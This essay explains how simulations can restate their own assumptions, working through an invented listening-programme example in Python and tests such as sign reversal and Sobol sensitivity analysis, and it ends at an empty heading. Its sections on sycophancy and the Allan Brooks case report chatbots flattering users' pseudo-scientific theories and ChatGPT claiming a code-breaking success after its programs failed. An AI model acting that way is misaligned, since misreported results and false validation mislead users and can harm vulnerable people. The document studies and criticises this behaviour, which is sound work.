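# How language models can critique simulations whose outputs restate their assumptions

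## What people bring to chatbots, and what a simulation can show

A computer simulation is a program that works out what follows from a set of rules and starting numbers. Scientists use simulations to study things they cannot easily experiment on, such as storms, epidemics and galaxies. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write such a program from a description in plain English. So people with no training in programming or statistics now produce simulations too, and many ask a chatbot whether the results hold up. Some of these are circular simulations, in which the author offers the output as evidence for a claim they had already written into the program's rules, its parameters (the fixed numbers it runs on) or the data used to test it. A language model acting as a critic, meaning one asked or trained to find faults in a piece of work,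 may catch this or miss it, and may praise the work either way.

The typical submission looks like a small research paper, most of it drafted by a chatbot. It contains code, usually in Python, and a table of effect sizes, which measure how much an outcome changes when some cause is present. It also has a section headed "falsifiable predictions", which is supposed to name observations that would count against the theory. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous eggsyntax, describes the people who send such work. They have discussed the idea with a chatbot at length, and the chatbot has often written the code or put the idea into mathematical form. They have not published peer-reviewed research in the area. Their theories tend to combine several fields and rely on words like "recursive", "emergent" and "coherence",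 along with newly coined terms.

### How common this is

Nobody seems to have counted these submissions directly. eggsyntax's claim that scientists are "flooded" with supposed breakthroughs is an impression, though LessWrong's moderators do have a label for rejected posts that look like products of an "LLM sycophancy trap". One reader under eggsyntax's post asked whether such people really exist. Another commenter was such a person, and had found the post while deep in a project that matched its warning signs. They felt "crushed and humiliated", half-persuaded themselves that the signs did not apply to them, and carried on. The experts they wrote to never answered.

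Better evidence comes from real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical tool use. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on measures including "reality distortion potential", the potential of a conversation to leave the user with false beliefs. Software grouped similar conversations into clusters, and a model summarised each cluster, so the researchers could look for patterns without reading private chats.

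One cluster is named "Pseudo-Scientific Breakthrough Validation in Physics and Mathematics". In conversations of roughly 15 to 60 exchanges, Claude responded to users' theories with words like "BREAKTHROUGH" and "PhD-LEVEL" and treated patterns in numbers as discoveries, without asking for experimental evidence or a rigorous proof. The users started out unsure but ended up claiming to have solved quantum gravity or P versus NP, or to have derived the fundamental constants of physics.

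The cluster's severity label is moderate. On the study's scale that level covers conversations in which the AI validates questionable beliefs or leaves a misperception unchallenged, while "severe" is for confirming delusions or supplying fabricated information. (A cluster of pseudoscientific medical claims did get the severe label.)

Sharma and colleagues do not report how many conversations are in this cluster. They sorted 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential into 132 clusters, an average of about 55 each, but cluster sizes can differ a great deal. Their headline rate of 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300, is for severe reality distortion potential, so it excludes this cluster, which is labeled moderate.

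There are other reasons to treat the numbers cautiously. The data cover one company's chatbot for about a week, and each conversation was analyzed separately, so a theory that someone built over a month of separate chats shows up only in pieces. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues also warn that the cluster summaries did not always match the underlying transcripts. The first filter might also have excluded some conversations about simulations before the rating began, because a user who asked for help with the code and never mentioned its importance could look like a case of purely technical use. The study is good evidence that the pattern exists and recurs often enough to form its own cluster, but it cannot give a rate for people who bring simulations.

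### The Allan Brooks case

The best-documented single case is Allan Brooks, a recruiter from the Toronto area who had not finished high school and had no history of mental illness. The New York Times obtained his full chat history in 2025 and analysed part of it, starting from the day the episode began. DT Next also published the investigation, as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. In May 2025 Brooks asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Over the next 21 days he spent 300 hours in the conversation, writing 90,000 words and getting back more than a million. The conversation produced "chronoarithmics", a supposed new mathematics in which numbers change over time.

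When Brooks wanted proof, ChatGPT relied heavily on simulations, including an attempt to break the encryption that protects global payments, and it reported that the attempt had succeeded. According to Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), Brooks had earlier followed the chatbot's instructions to run Python code on his own laptop without knowing what the code did. The Times found that ChatGPT had first written real programs for the encryption problem and, when these failed, reported success anyway. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom the newspaper consulted, was unsurprised. He said that a language model asked for code to verify something will often "take the path of least resistance and just cheat".

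Because of these results, Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency and other bodies to warn them. He also asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time the answer was that the work was real.

It ended after Brooks consulted another chatbot. On 24 May he described the work to Google's Gemini as a neutral hypothetical, and Gemini put the chance of its being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". But according to Milton, Brooks had already tried Gemini some days before with more leading prompts, and that reply dwelt on how nearly unprecedented his mind would be if the theory were viable. The Times also gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the middle of the ChatGPT conversation to continue, and both carried on much as ChatGPT had.

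Those models are now well over a year old. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI said the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Brooks is suing OpenAI. The article also reports an estimate of at least 17 known cases of people falling into delusional spirals after long conversations with chatbots. That number is small, and it includes only cases that went badly enough for someone to report them. A person with a doubtful simulation about volunteering or crop yields is usually not in crisis, and may only have been told that the work is good.

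### Sycophancy

This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user more than the model's own assessment supports. If a chatbot praises a simulation because it failed to detect the fault, it has made an error of competence. The praise is sycophantic if the same model would have pointed out the fault when asked about the same code neutrally. The two look identical to the user, but they probably need different remedies.

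Sharma and colleagues found that sycophantic validation was the most common way in which Claude's answers risked distorting a user's picture of reality. The second most common was "false precision", in which Claude gave specific figures for things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

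In the chat logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. One chatbot called a user's remark "the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The logs came from people who had been through a delusional spiral, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary use.

A chatbot can also be sycophantic without saying anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), which cites Brooks as an example, formally models a user who updates beliefs by the rules of probability while talking to a chatbot. Even a chatbot restricted to true statements could send this user into a delusional spiral by selecting only facts that confirmed what the user already believed. A chatbot can mislead a user about a simulation in a similar way, by truthfully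 saying only that the code is clean, runs without errors and computes the statistics correctly.

### What a simulation does

In the Brooks case, the chatbot made up its success. In many submissions, though, the code does run and prints the numbers that the paper reports. The value of those numbers depends on what a simulation can show.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that explores the behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. The program takes the state of a system at one moment, applies the model's rules to calculate the state at the next moment, and repeats. Everything in the output follows from the rules, the parameters, the starting state and any random numbers the program draws.

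That can still teach people a great deal, because nobody can see all the consequences of a set of rules just by reading them. The classic example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed individuals from two groups on a chessboard, one to a square. Each individual moved to a free square if too small a share of its neighbours belonged to its own group. Strong preferences segregated the board, as expected, but Schelling found that even mild ones could tip an integrated board into full segregation. The model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation under these rules, even though no rule specifies that outcome. A researcher would still have to study an actual city to find out whether its residents have such preferences or move house for such reasons.

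Other simulations use random numbers to calculate. To estimate pi, a program can scatter points at random over a square containing a circle that touches all four sides. The share of points that land in the circle approaches pi divided by four as the number of points grows. People call this the Monte Carlo method, and they often use the name for any simulation that averages many random draws.

The encyclopedia lists three broad purposes for simulations: predicting data we don't yet have, understanding existing data, and heuristic uses such as exploring an idea or explaining it to others. Someone who has simulated a social programme usually wants evidence that the programme works, not just an illustration. To provide that evidence, the model needs some connection to the real world, and modellers have two standard ways of making one.

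Calibration means adjusting a simulation's parameters until its output matches known data. For example, a health agency can tune the infection rate in an influenza model until the simulated epidemic follows last winter's recorded cases. Validation means comparing the simulation with data that weren't used to build or adjust it. The agency could do this by checking the tuned model, without further changes, against this winter's cases. A model can be well calibrated and still fail validation. With enough adjustable parameters, it will closely follow almost any past winter even if it has the mechanism of infection wrong, so a match with last winter's cases is weak evidence for the model, and a match with this winter's is much stronger. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg's warning that simulation results "are not automatically reliable", and much of the expertise in the field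 goes into deciding which ones to trust.

### The listening programme

In an invented example, a user has a theory that people volunteer more when their town runs a "listening programme", in which trained staff visit residents and ask what matters to them. Over several evenings, the user and a chatbot turn the theory into a paper with a simulation. The paper names three mechanisms and gives each a multiplier, a number that scales the outcome to represent that mechanism's effect.

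| Mechanism | Explanation in the paper | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Listening | Residents who feel heard give more time | 1.5 |
| Network | Volunteers bring in friends and neighbours | 1.3 |
| Feedback | Residents see results and stay involved | 1.2 |

The code compares 10,000 simulated towns that have the programme with 10,000 that do not. Researchers call each such group an arm.

```python
import numpy as np
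from scipy import stats

rng = np.random.default_rng()
n = 10_000                            # towns per arm

control = rng.normal(2.0, 0.5, n)     # hours per resident
treated = rng.normal(2.0, 0.5, n)

treated = treated * 1.5               # listening
treated = treated * 1.3               # network
treated = treated * 1.2               # feedback

print(treated.mean() / control.mean())
print(stats.ttest_ind(treated, control).pvalue)
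```

The program draws each town's baseline, the monthly hours of volunteering per resident, from a bell curve with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two thirds of towns start between 1.5 and 2.5 hours. It then applies the three multipliers in the treated towns. The last two lines print the ratio of average hours between the two groups of towns, followed by a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of numbers came from the same distribution.

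The paper reports that the listening programme produces a 2.34-fold increase in volunteering across 20,000 towns, with p below 0.001. Its "Falsifiable predictions" section adds that real towns that adopt the programme will respond the same way "once resonance is reached". The user pastes all of this into a new chat and asks whether the simulation shows that the programme works, and whether the paper is ready to go to the town council.

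## How a simulation comes to restate its assumptions

In the listening-programme code, the treated towns differ from the control towns only by the three multipliers. Their product, 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.2, is 2.34, which is the paper's main result. The user could have calculated it without running the simulation.

So the simulation shows only what the programme would do if the multipliers were right, and the council still needs to know whether they are.

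### An effect written into the code

This is the simplest form of circular simulation. An assumed effect goes in as a number and comes out as a finding, because certain lines of the code apply that number to only one group. The program is short enough that this is easy to see once someone points it out, but it is hard to notice from the output.

The program almost never prints exactly 2.34, because the random baselines make the answer vary from run to run, as a real measurement would. *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* (Beisbart and Norton, 2012) shows the same variation in a Monte Carlo estimate of pi divided by four, which is 0.785398. Two runs with 100 random numbers gave 0.816 and 0.773, and two with 10,000 gave 0.785 and 0.787. More draws brought the estimates closer to a value that geometry had already fixed, just as the user had already fixed the listening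 code's value by typing three numbers.

The p-value is more misleading still. It depends on the z-score, which is the gap between the two groups divided by the standard error, the typical size of the random error in that gap. The multipliers raise the treated towns' mean from 2.0 to 4.68 hours and stretch their standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.17. With 10,000 towns per arm, this gives:

- gap = 4.68 − 2.00 = 2.68
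- standard error = √((1.17² + 0.50²) / 10,000) ≈ 0.0127
- z-score = gap / standard error ≈ 210

Particle physicists conventionally announce a discovery at a z-score of 5. At a z-score of 210, the p-value is so small that the program prints it as 0.0. But the z-score grows with the square root of the number of towns, and the user can simulate as many towns as the computer's memory will hold.

| Towns per arm | Ratio in 95% of runs | z-score |
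|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.18 to 2.50 | about 21 |
| 10,000 | 2.32 to 2.36 | about 210 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.338 to 2.342 | about 2,100 |

Each extra town in the simulation is one more draw from a random number generator, so a larger sample doesn't reduce uncertainty about real towns, as it would in a survey of them. The test can only detect a difference between the two groups' numbers, which the program created by multiplying one group's numbers by 2.34.

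The assumed effect is harder to find in a longer program. It may be in a settings file, or in a rule that makes treated residents accept an invitation to volunteer 60% of the time and other residents 40%. Sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see which ones drive the output, will usually reveal it.

### Circles in definitions and data

Suppose the user deletes the multipliers and instead measures success by a "community engagement score", which adds the hours that residents volunteer each month to the hours they spend talking with programme staff. In a town without the programme, residents volunteer for 2.0 hours and score 2.0. In a town with it, they volunteer for 2.0 hours, talk with staff for half an hour, and score 2.5. The user can now report that the programme raises engagement by 25%, but the entire increase comes from counting the programme's own activity as engagement.

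Real data would not help here, because a survey of actual towns that used the same score would find the same increase. The problem is the score's construct validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, report gaps of this general kind in how recent professional social simulations define the phenomenon they are meant to reproduce.

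A simulation can also restate real data that were used to tune it. Suppose a town that ran the programme recorded 3.1 hours per resident afterwards, up from 2.0. The user lowers the multipliers to 1.25, 1.15 and 1.08, whose product is about 1.55, and the simulated towns now average 3.1 hours. If the user then claims that the model "matches real-world data to within 1%", the match shows only how well the tuning went, because the model was calibrated to the 3.1 figure and did not predict it.

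The match doesn't support the three mechanisms either. Multipliers of 1.55, 1 and 1 would fit equally well, and so would a general rise in volunteering that had nothing to do with the programme. Different rules for individuals can produce the same overall pattern, which modellers call equifinality. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) describes an established defence, which is to require one set of rules to reproduce several patterns at once.

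Another defence is to keep some data out of the tuning. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, describe a shopping simulation whose designers used some real Amazon purchase histories to set up the simulated customers and kept the rest to compare with what those customers went on to buy.

Testing a method can be circular in a similar way. Suppose the user writes a statistical procedure that estimates the three multipliers from town records. No suitable records exist, so the user generates some with the listening code, switching each mechanism on or off at random. The procedure then recovers 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2. Researchers who reconstruct images from scanner readings use the term "inverse crime" for generating test readings with the same equations that the reconstruction method assumes, which makes the method seem to perform better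 than it will in a hospital.

The test can catch a broken procedure, since a working one should succeed on data made to suit it. This is part of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as verification, which means checking that a program solves its own equations correctly. But in real towns the mechanisms may overlap. The neighbours whom volunteers bring in might mostly be people who would have come forward after a staff visit anyway. In that case the effects don't simply multiply, and the procedure will give wrong estimates. Its perfect score on synthetic data didn't reveal this problem because the synthetic towns were built so that the effects multiply.

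### Simulated people

The user could have a language model play the residents instead of multiplying hours. An agent-based model simulates many individuals, called agents, who follow rules and react to one another. In a generative agent-based model, a language model replaces most of the rules. The language model receives a description of a person and a situation, and writes what the person does next.

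A modeller can now write the effect into the prompt as a sentence. If each resident's prompt includes "You give more of your time when people listen to you", then residents who receive a visit will volunteer more. The sentence serves the same purpose as the 1.5, but it looks like a description of the resident's character. Zhao and colleagues discuss such prompts as a form of "cheating". They don't object to one if the author only wants to show that the agents can produce the behaviour. An author who wants to explain real behaviour should state whether the prompt represents a real mechanism or just forces the right output.

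Deleting the sentence may not be enough. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, and Taillandier and colleagues warn that agents built on them tend towards polite consensus, which a researcher can mistake for a social process. In a simulation of Reddit that Larooij and Törnberg describe, an early like or dislike on a comment swayed later agents more than it sways people. A simulated resident who is asked to volunteer after meeting a friendly staff member will probably say yes too often. That effect comes from the chatbot's training, not from anything the user wrote or any fact about residents.

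Even when a simulation gets the average right, it may get the spread wrong. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a game where each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as human players, around 33, 50 and 66, but chose other numbers much less often than people did. They call this acting like an "average persona". The lack of variety matters when simulating volunteering, where a few unusually committed people may do much of the work.

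Language models also bring back the problem of validating on the calibration data, in a form that is harder to detect. When a researcher uses simulated people to "predict" a past event, the model's training data may already include accounts of it. This could affect WarAgent, a simulation in which agents play countries in the world wars, because its designers compared the agents' alliances and declarations of war with the historical ones. Wu and colleagues point out that hiding names in such tests does not reliably prevent the problem, since a model can often infer the scenario from the remaining details.

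Zhao and colleagues found that many papers defend a claim about a whole simulated society with evidence that single agents work properly, for example that they can remember facts. The listening simulation does need agents that can remember a conversation, but their ability to do so doesn't show that being listened to makes people volunteer.

### Judging a simulation by how real it looks

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language models play people who interact. In 22 of them, the only primary form of validation was subjective, and 15 had no other validation at all. Some of these studies asked experts, crowd workers or a language model whether the behaviour seemed human. Others pointed out that the output resembled a well-known social pattern, such as conformity or an echo chamber, without measuring the resemblance. (Zhao and colleagues cite the figure of 22 as the number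 of studies that relied on "believability", which is a little narrower than what the review counted.)

Subjective validation is circular when the judge shares the simulation's assumptions. A user who believes that listening makes people generous sets up residents who behave that way, then reads the transcripts and finds them true to life. A chatbot's opinion adds little if the same model played the residents. Larooij and Törnberg write that, at its worst, subjective validation means asking a language model to rate its own believability.

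Human judges also have weaknesses. Larooij and Törnberg note that people are poor at recognising machine-written text, and that researchers can easily bias the test in the simulation's favour by showing judges one text at a time instead of real and simulated texts side by side. Taillandier and colleagues coined the term "Fluency Fallacy" for judges' failure to tell sound decisions from unsound ones when both come with articulate justifications. They propose a way to measure the fallacy but have not yet measured it. They also warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulated environment makes unchecked behaviour seem credible. For example, adding real street maps and census ages to the listening simulation would make it look much more serious without supporting its assumption about listening.

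A simulation can be realistic in ways that are irrelevant to the question it is meant to answer. Larooij and Törnberg criticise researchers who simulate social media to test the effect of a platform's algorithm, but mainly check whether the agents' posts read like real posts. When and how users react to one another matters much more for that purpose.

Other reviews are somewhat more favorable. Of the 21 studies that Wu and colleagues examined, 14 compared their results with some human baseline, and 18 limited their claims to broad qualitative patterns. Wu and colleagues also found at least partial sensitivity analysis in 20 of the 21, whereas Larooij and Törnberg concluded that no study in the field had done the necessary sensitivity analysis and that most relied on a single run. The two reviews drew on different samples, since Wu and colleagues chose highly cited work and papers from leading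 conferences. They also applied different standards, since nine of the studies that Wu and colleagues credited with sensitivity analysis had varied only one thing.

Researchers were publishing simulations without fully validating them before language models existed. *What's wrong with social simulations?* (Arnold, 2014) draws on a survey of 279 articles with agent-based models, published between 1998 and 2008. In the survey, 65% of the articles were judged not to have completely validated their models. Those articles came from professional researchers who had reviewers and editors. A person working alone with a chatbot has neither, and would probably not do better.

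An unvalidated simulation can still help people think. Zhao and colleagues describe a year-long project in which a university's emergency planners helped design evacuation simulations. The planners doubted that the simulations could predict anything, but seeing the simulated crowd do something wrong reminded them of things they knew and had not written down, such as the need for wheelchair ramps.

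### Whether every simulation is circular

The user has a good reply to this. The premises of any valid deduction already contain its conclusion, and a simulation is a long deduction from its rules and starting numbers. So climate and epidemic models must be circular too, and a charge that applies to every simulation can't be a reason to reject this paper in particular.

Beisbart and Norton accept most of that argument. They distinguish two ways of learning about the world, discovery and inference. In discovery, someone interferes with a thing and watches what happens, as Robert Millikan did when he suspended charged oil drops in an electric field to measure the electron's charge. In inference, people reason from knowledge they already have. Beisbart and Norton argue that simulations are entirely inference, even when they use random numbers. A patient enough person could check every step by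 hand. Whatever we learn from a simulation about the world outside the computer has to come from knowledge that went in at the start.

*Why computer simulations are not inferences*, a reply to Beisbart and Norton, accepts that simulations respect the logic of deductive arguments but denies that people learn from them as they learn from arguments. It treats simulations as surrogate experiments, which researchers knowingly perform on the wrong kind of system. The dispute makes little difference to the council, because on either view nobody has observed a town.

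A deduction can teach people something, though the user assumed in their reply that it can't. Beisbart and Norton point out that an inference can produce new knowledge because nobody knew the result beforehand. The laws of motion fix how a pendulum will swing, but someone who knows the laws still has to work out the motion, which a computer can do in thousands of tiny steps. In *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* (2000), Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock similarly see a role for simulations as thought experiments whose consequences follow from the premises, but not obviously.

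Beisbart (2021) traces much of the philosophical interest in opacity to Paul Humphreys, for whom the link between input and output is opaque roughly because nobody can know all the computational steps. But a program can also be opaque to its user for uninteresting reasons. The listening code is opaque to someone who can't read Python, and if a chatbot spread the same three multiplications over 2,000 lines, even a programmer would need an afternoon to find them. In both cases the link is trivial once someone has explained it. The value of a simulation depends on whether the result still surprises someone who understands the rules.

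Schelling's segregation model passes this test. When one household moves away, its neighbours from the same group each have one fewer neighbour like themselves, and some may then have too few to stay. They move too, and the change spreads across the board. A person can understand the rule perfectly and still expect people who would be happy in a mixed area to end up in one. According to Arnold, later variants of the model have confirmed that the board segregates even when households require far fewer than half of their neighbours to be like themselves.

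If the three multipliers are right, the 2.34 must be right as well, so the multipliers cannot be more probable than the 2.34. The same is true of the premises and conclusion of any valid deduction. A deduction can still change the mind of someone who accepts the premises, doubts the conclusion, and has not noticed that one leads to the other. Many people could have been in that position before Schelling, but it is hard to imagine a councillor who is. Someone who doubts that the programme more than doubles volunteering will not already believe that listening multiplies it by 1.5, recruitment by another 1.3 and feedback by another 1.2.

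This suggests that a simulation is uninformative about a claim when its key assumption is as disputed as the claim itself and the step from one to the other is trivial. Both conditions have to hold. When a council multiplies staff numbers by pay rates to work out next year's wage bill, the step is trivial, but the result is useful because nobody disputes the inputs. Schelling's assumption, by contrast, is open to dispute. Arnold cites research suggesting that people respond more to how they expect a neighbourhood to change than to its present mix, so he considers the model falsified as an account of real cities. Its result about mild preferences still holds, because that result is only about the model's rule.

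The philosopher Wendy Parker makes a similar demand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she asks whether a simulation would have been unlikely to give its result if the hypothesis were false. The listening code fails this test because it prints about 2.34 whether or not the programme works anywhere.

Both halves of the criterion are matters of degree, and a simulation can be circular as evidence for one claim in a paper but not for another. Suppose the user adds a map on which volunteers in one town sometimes recruit people in the next. It may be far from obvious how quickly volunteering spreads, or whether it stalls at a river, and the user could learn something about that from the simulation. The simulation would still be circular as evidence that the programme increases volunteering, because the multipliers guarantee an increase.

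### "It's only a model"

An author who hears this criticism often retreats to a more modest claim. *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) describes how this retreat works in finance and economics. A chameleon is a model whose assumptions have a doubtful connection to the real world but whose conclusions people apply to it without enough scrutiny. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes Pfleiderer on how one begins. Somebody builds a "bookshelf model", whose terms seem related to the world and whose assumptions are just realistic enough that readers won't dismiss them at once. The model becomes a chameleon when people apply its conclusions to the real world.

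Pfleiderer blames two ideas in particular for the persistence of chameleons. One is that nobody should judge a model by its assumptions. The other is that all models deserve equal standing until someone has run a definitive test. Under the second idea, the listening paper's model would still have equal standing when the council votes, since no one is likely to run a definitive test before then.

The paper claims on its first page that the programme produces a 2.34-fold increase in volunteering. If a councillor asks where the 1.5 came from, the user can answer that this is an exploratory model and that all models simplify. That answer makes the question sound pedantic and leaves the first-page claim unchanged. Arnold asks authors who do this "How do we know it's true?" if the simulation is about the world, and "Why should we care about the results?" if it only serves a theoretical purpose.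 Authors may choose which question to answer, but they have to answer it for the claim on the first page.

Arnold's main example is a pair of computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s. In this game, two players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. A simple strategy called Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, won both tournaments. Hardly anyone could have deduced that result from the rules, so the simulation was not circular.

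Arnold argues that each of Axelrod's general conclusions about the iterated prisoner's dilemma fails in some variant of the game, and that the results depend on exact payoffs, which researchers usually can't measure in real life. Biologists tried to apply the model to sticklebacks that swim out in pairs to inspect a predator, and eventually gave up. Zhao and colleagues recount that Axelrod had suggested that advice to players of the game might also serve as advice to national leaders. So even when a simulation's results don't just restate its assumptions, they can be a poor guide to the world.

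Zhao and colleagues offer a checklist that sorts simulations into four levels, which makes it harder to shift unnoticed from one claim to another. A Level 0 model is a sandbox with no particular target phenomenon. At Level 1, the author has defined a target phenomenon precisely, and the model may reproduce it by any means, including hard-coding. Level 2 adds a hypothesis about how the phenomenon arises and a mapping from parts of the program to parts of the world. Level 3 adds evidence, such as survey data behind a parameter. A low level is acceptable as long as the author's claims stay at that level too.

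The listening paper might appear to reach Level 2, since each multiplier has the name of a mechanism beside it. A comment in the code is enough to create the mapping that the checklist requires, so the checklist would not catch the circularity by itself. But the paper also has a problem below that level, with its target. Zhao and colleagues treat a phenomenon as a stable pattern or event that people can reliably infer from data, and they quote the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that an explanation can fail because its author has tried to explain a fictitious phenomenon. Schelling was explaining segregation in real cities, whereas the user has three mechanisms for a rise in volunteering that nobody has recorded in any town.

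## Tests that show whether the output was built in

A critic that can run the user's code doesn't have to settle what counts as circular in general. It can change the program and watch what happens to the result. A sensible order, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, is:

1. State the headline claim as a number, and rerun the program to confirm that it prints that number.
2. Trace which lines and parameters determine the number.
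3. Reduce those lines to a formula, if possible.
4. Set the disputed effect to zero.
5. Reverse its sign.
6. Vary all the inputs together, and work out how much of the output's variation comes from each.
7. Fit a rival model that leaves out the claimed cause.
8. Compare the model with data that nobody used to build it.

On the listening code, the first five take a few minutes.

### Reducing the program to a formula

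The listening paper's main claim is that the programme multiplies volunteering by 2.34. Rerunning the code is worthwhile even when the claim looks clear, because a chatbot may have reported a number that no code produced, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks. This paper's code does print about 2.34.

To trace the number, the critic works backwards from the line that prints it. That leads to the three multipliers, which apply only to the treated towns, and to the baseline of 2.0 hours, which both groups share:

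ratio ≈ (2.0 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.2) / 2.0 = 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.34

A critic can check that the baseline cancels out by raising it to 100 hours a month. The ratio stays at 2.34, although the treated residents now volunteer for 234 hours a month, which is more than a full-time job. The headline ratio therefore doesn't depend on the only number in the formula that a council could look up.

Many programs are too long or complicated for a critic to derive a formula for the output, and if agents react to one another, there may be no such formula. The critic can still change the inputs and see how the output changes, without understanding everything in between.

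### Switching the effect off and reversing it

Software engineers do something similar when they test scientific programs. Nobody knows the correct output of such a program in advance, so testers can't check the output against it. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (2022) describes an alternative called metamorphic testing, in which the tester predicts how the output should change when a particular input changes.

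For a multiplier, "no effect" means 1, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing.

| Listening | Network | Feedback | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.51 |

The effect, a ratio of 1.4, disappears when all three multipliers are set to 1. This rules out the possibility that anything else in the code favours the treated towns.

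The zero test shows only that the result depends on the assumption, not that the simulation is circular. A correct epidemic model will also show no benefit from a vaccine whose effectiveness is set to zero.

Reversing the sign is more revealing. With multipliers of 0.8, each mechanism discourages volunteering, and the program prints about 0.51. The z-score is still around 174, so the program still prints a p-value of 0.0. The user could submit the same paper, with the same 20,000 towns and p below 0.001, as evidence that listening programmes halve volunteering. No other part of the code limits or offsets the multipliers, so the values the user enters determine the direction of the result.

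An informative simulation would behave differently. Suppose the user drops the network multiplier and simulates recruitment instead, with each volunteer, including those recruited, bringing in r others on average. If r is below 1 and the town is large, each original volunteer eventually accounts for an average of 1/(1 − r) volunteers, including themselves. That is 1.25 when r is 0.2, 2 when r is 0.5, and 10 when r is 0.9.

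Setting r to zero still removes the effect, so this model does no better than the listening code on that test. But the output is no longer a number someone typed in. Many people wouldn't guess that raising r from 0.2 to 0.3 barely changes the total, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it. The council can also measure r by asking volunteers who invited them. The model still can't show that a listening programme would change r.

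### Dividing up the variance

Changing inputs by hand shows what the program can do, but the user is unsure about all three multipliers at once. Sensitivity analysis deals with this by working out how much of the uncertainty in the output comes from the uncertainty in each input. A common method uses Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The critic gives each input a range of plausible values, runs the program many times with values drawn from those ranges, and measures the variance of the output. The first-order index of an input is the share of that variance which would disappear, on average, if someone could fix the input at its true value:

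S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the output, X_i is the input, and E[Y | X_i] is the average output when X_i stays at one value and everything else varies. An index of 1 means that the input determines the output by itself. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) notes that first-order indices can't add up to more than 1. They can add up to less, because some inputs matter only in combination. The total index of an input includes its share of those combined effects:

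T_i = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X_i)] / Var(Y)

The listening code is easiest to analyse on a log scale, where multiplication becomes addition:

log(ratio) = log(listening) + log(network) + log(feedback)

If the user is equally unsure about each term and the errors are independent, each multiplier accounts for a third of the variance. First-order and total indices are the same because the terms add. If the user is twice as unsure about listening, meaning the standard deviation of its logarithm is twice that of the others, listening accounts for 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or two thirds, of the variance.

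On the ordinary scale, the multipliers interact slightly. When each has a standard deviation of 20%, each has a first-order index of 0.32 and a total index of 0.35, and about 4% of the variance comes from their interaction. The baseline contributes none of the variance, and the random draws, which are the whole reason for simulating 20,000 towns, contribute about 0.01%. Almost all the uncertainty about the headline result therefore comes from the three multipliers, which are guesses, and the user would learn far more by measuring one of them than by simulating another million towns.

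*SSRCA* (2025), a study of agent-based models, describes the standard sampling scheme for this calculation. The scheme needs N(Q + 2) combinations of inputs, where Q is the number of inputs and N is usually a power of two. With three inputs and N at 1,024, a program like this needs 5,120 runs, which a laptop could finish in under a minute. That many runs could be unaffordable if a language model played every resident.

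There are several ways to get this wrong. Many modellers change one input at a time and keep the rest at their usual values. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, show that with ten inputs this leaves more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. They reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third worked this way. The shortcut is fine for linear models, but only 7% of the papers clearly had one. (The listening code is linear on the log scale, so it would get away with it.)

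The standard formulas also need inputs that vary independently, as *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) points out. Their independence is doubtful here, because someone who is too hopeful about listening is probably too hopeful about recruitment as well.

The worst mistake is to leave out the disputed inputs, because an input that never varies has a sensitivity index of zero. If the user, or the chatbot helping them, varies only the baseline, the spread and the number of towns, the ratio will stay close to 2.34, and the paper will present this as a robustness check even though the disputed inputs were never tested. Saltelli and colleagues quote a definition of pseudo-science that fits this case, as work "where uncertainties in inputs must be suppressed lest outputs become indeterminate".

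### Rival models and unused data

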